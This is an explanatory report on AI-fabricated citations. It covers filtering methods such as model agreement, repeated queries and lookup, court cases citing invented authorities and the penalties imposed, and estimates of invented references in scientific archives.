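Subject-specific thresholds most disadvantage people who ask about thinly covered places and topics. Naser reports a 2024 study in which Mugaanyi and colleagues checked 3,451 citations from four models and found hallucination rates above 80% for prompts that mentioned lower-income countries. Under a strict threshold, a model with rates that high would refuse most requests about those countries while answering many about richer ones. A deployer can reduce the harm by sending declined questions to a search engine or a human adviser, but has to pay for either.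 Letting the model reason before it answers may help it recall some stored facts, but also leads some models to guess more often.

Confidence thresholds work only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For several of the small models that Jiang and colleagues tested on rare diseases, confidence hardly separated them. No threshold would make such a model useful for those diseases, so the deployer would have to use another model or exclude the subject from the deployment.

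### Agreement between models and repeated answers

Naser tested two ways to filter citations without looking them up. The first keeps a citation only if several models give it in response to the same request. Among titles that only one of the ten models cited, 16.5% matched a real paper. The share rose to 87.4% for titles that two models cited and 95.6% for titles that three or more cited. (Elsewhere the paper gives 91.8% for three models, which probably means exactly three.)

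The second filter is to ask one model the same question three times. Of the citations that appeared only once, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Real papers tend to recur because the model has learned them, while invented titles usually change between attempts.

Both filters triple the number of queries, although asking two models would give most of the benefit of asking three. They also discard real papers. For every 1,000 titles that only one model cites, the first filter removes about 165 real ones, probably the less famous papers. The real papers in Naser's sample were already unusually prominent, with a median citation count of 359 to more than 1,100 depending on the model, compared with a typical median of 50 to 100 in these fields. A researcher who keeps only the papers that models agree on will get a list with fewer fabrications, but one more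 likely to consist of well-known papers.

The published percentages may also overstate how well the filters work. If they include the prompts that supplied a list of papers, some of the agreement comes from models copying the same real titles, and the filters would work less well on requests that don't include such a list.

Different models can make the same errors. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had an overlap of 0.54 (the number of titles both gave divided by the number either gave), compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for most pairs of models. Agreement between two models from one developer is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between models from different developers, though these too may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

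The filters suit citations better than many other facts because two models will rarely invent the same long title by chance. But if three models guess independently among four equally likely options, all three will agree one time in 16. They will agree more often if one wrong option is better known than the others. Repeating the question also won't expose an error that a model makes consistently.

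Looking up a citation is usually a better check than asking another model about it. Naser's program took a median of 1.2 seconds per citation. But automatic lookup raises false alarms. In the first pass by Zhao and colleagues, 4.9% of references (about two in a list of 40) had no match, and many of these were news articles, other non-academic sources or titles the program had misread. A person has to check the unmatched references. A successful lookup shows only that the paper exists, so someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

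### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has kept a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations since April 2025. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, along with some in which the use of AI was only alleged. The database had about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

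Judges and arbitrators have also relied on invented material. In Georgia, a prosecutor's false citations ended up in a trial court's order in a criminal case. The state's supreme court vacated the order in May 2026 and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. A court in Québec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities. Fabrication also extends beyond case law. In a New Mexico murder appeal, a lawyer submitted police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Someone would have had to compare the filing with the trial record to catch that, since a search for invented cases would have missed it.

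Most of the recorded cases involve people without lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries in October for people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classified 64% of its entries as involving people without a lawyer. Lee warns that we can't tell from such figures which group makes errors more often, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI.

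Tools sold to lawyers appear in these cases too. Courts usually didn't identify the tool, but Vaquill found 30 to 40 American entries that involved lawyers and named a specialist legal product. In one, *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel.

### Is the number of court cases falling?

The quarterly totals have fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin told Robert that better models largely explain the decline and that, all things considered, there aren't many cases. Lee is less optimistic, having expected better technology to make the problem insignificant by now.

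Part of the decline may come from a delay in finding cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin has added about 230 older decisions since the end of 2025, when the total was 712. The totals for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

The errors may also be getting harder to find. In February 2026 the judges of the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). An opposing lawyer can discover in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to discover that the filing misquotes or misrepresents it.

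Counts of cases depend on how often people check filings, how often judges write about what they find, and how easily researchers can obtain the decisions. Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States because court records are easier to obtain there. A country or field of law with few entries may have few errors or few people looking for them.

### What courts now require

Courts mostly rely on lawyers' existing duty to check what they file, whichever tool they used. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) requires law firm managers to set clear policies on AI. The opinion lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, so a firm could reasonably check an obscure district court ruling more closely than a summary of a famous case.

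Some courts have gone further. UNC Law Library reports that a 2026 change to one state's rules requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for AI but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm whose lawyers had filed invented material. It also suspended the lawyers for six months and fined them $2,500 each.

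Among the American entries that involve lawyers and give a dollar figure above $1, the median penalty is $3,000 and the highest is about $110,000, which includes legal fees as well as fines. Judges tend to be harsher when lawyers hide their use of AI. The law firm Steptoe quotes a Ninth Circuit panel that saw "no upside to denying the use of generative AI". Repeated warnings don't always work. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised to stop citing invented cases, then did it again in the next sentence.

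If a rule requires lawyers to check every citation, nobody needs to know which subjects the model is weak in. But *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation isn't enough to make a legal claim reliable, because the case must also support the claim and apply in the right jurisdiction and at the right date.

### Invented references in science and medicine

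Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of invented references from the rise in unmatched references after language models became widely available, to allow for misprints and missing records that existed before. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (peer-reviewed journal articles), 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

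A subject in which models are fairly reliable can still produce many published errors if its researchers use the models heavily. Naser found the fewest fabricated citations in AI research, but computer science was among the fields with the highest rates of invented references in actual papers. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate of invented references rose with the estimated use of AI in writing (a correlation of 0.44).

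Existing checks catch only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Peer reviewers are experts in the subject, so expertise is evidently not enough to catch invented references if nobody looks them up.

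Medicine is heavily affected because so much of its literature goes through PubMed Central. In August 2025 that archive gained an estimated 8,140 invented references, more than the other three collections combined. A clinician who looks for the evidence behind a recommendation may find that the cited study doesn't exist, and someone writing a later review may copy the reference without checking it. These figures don't measure how often invented references change a patient's treatment.
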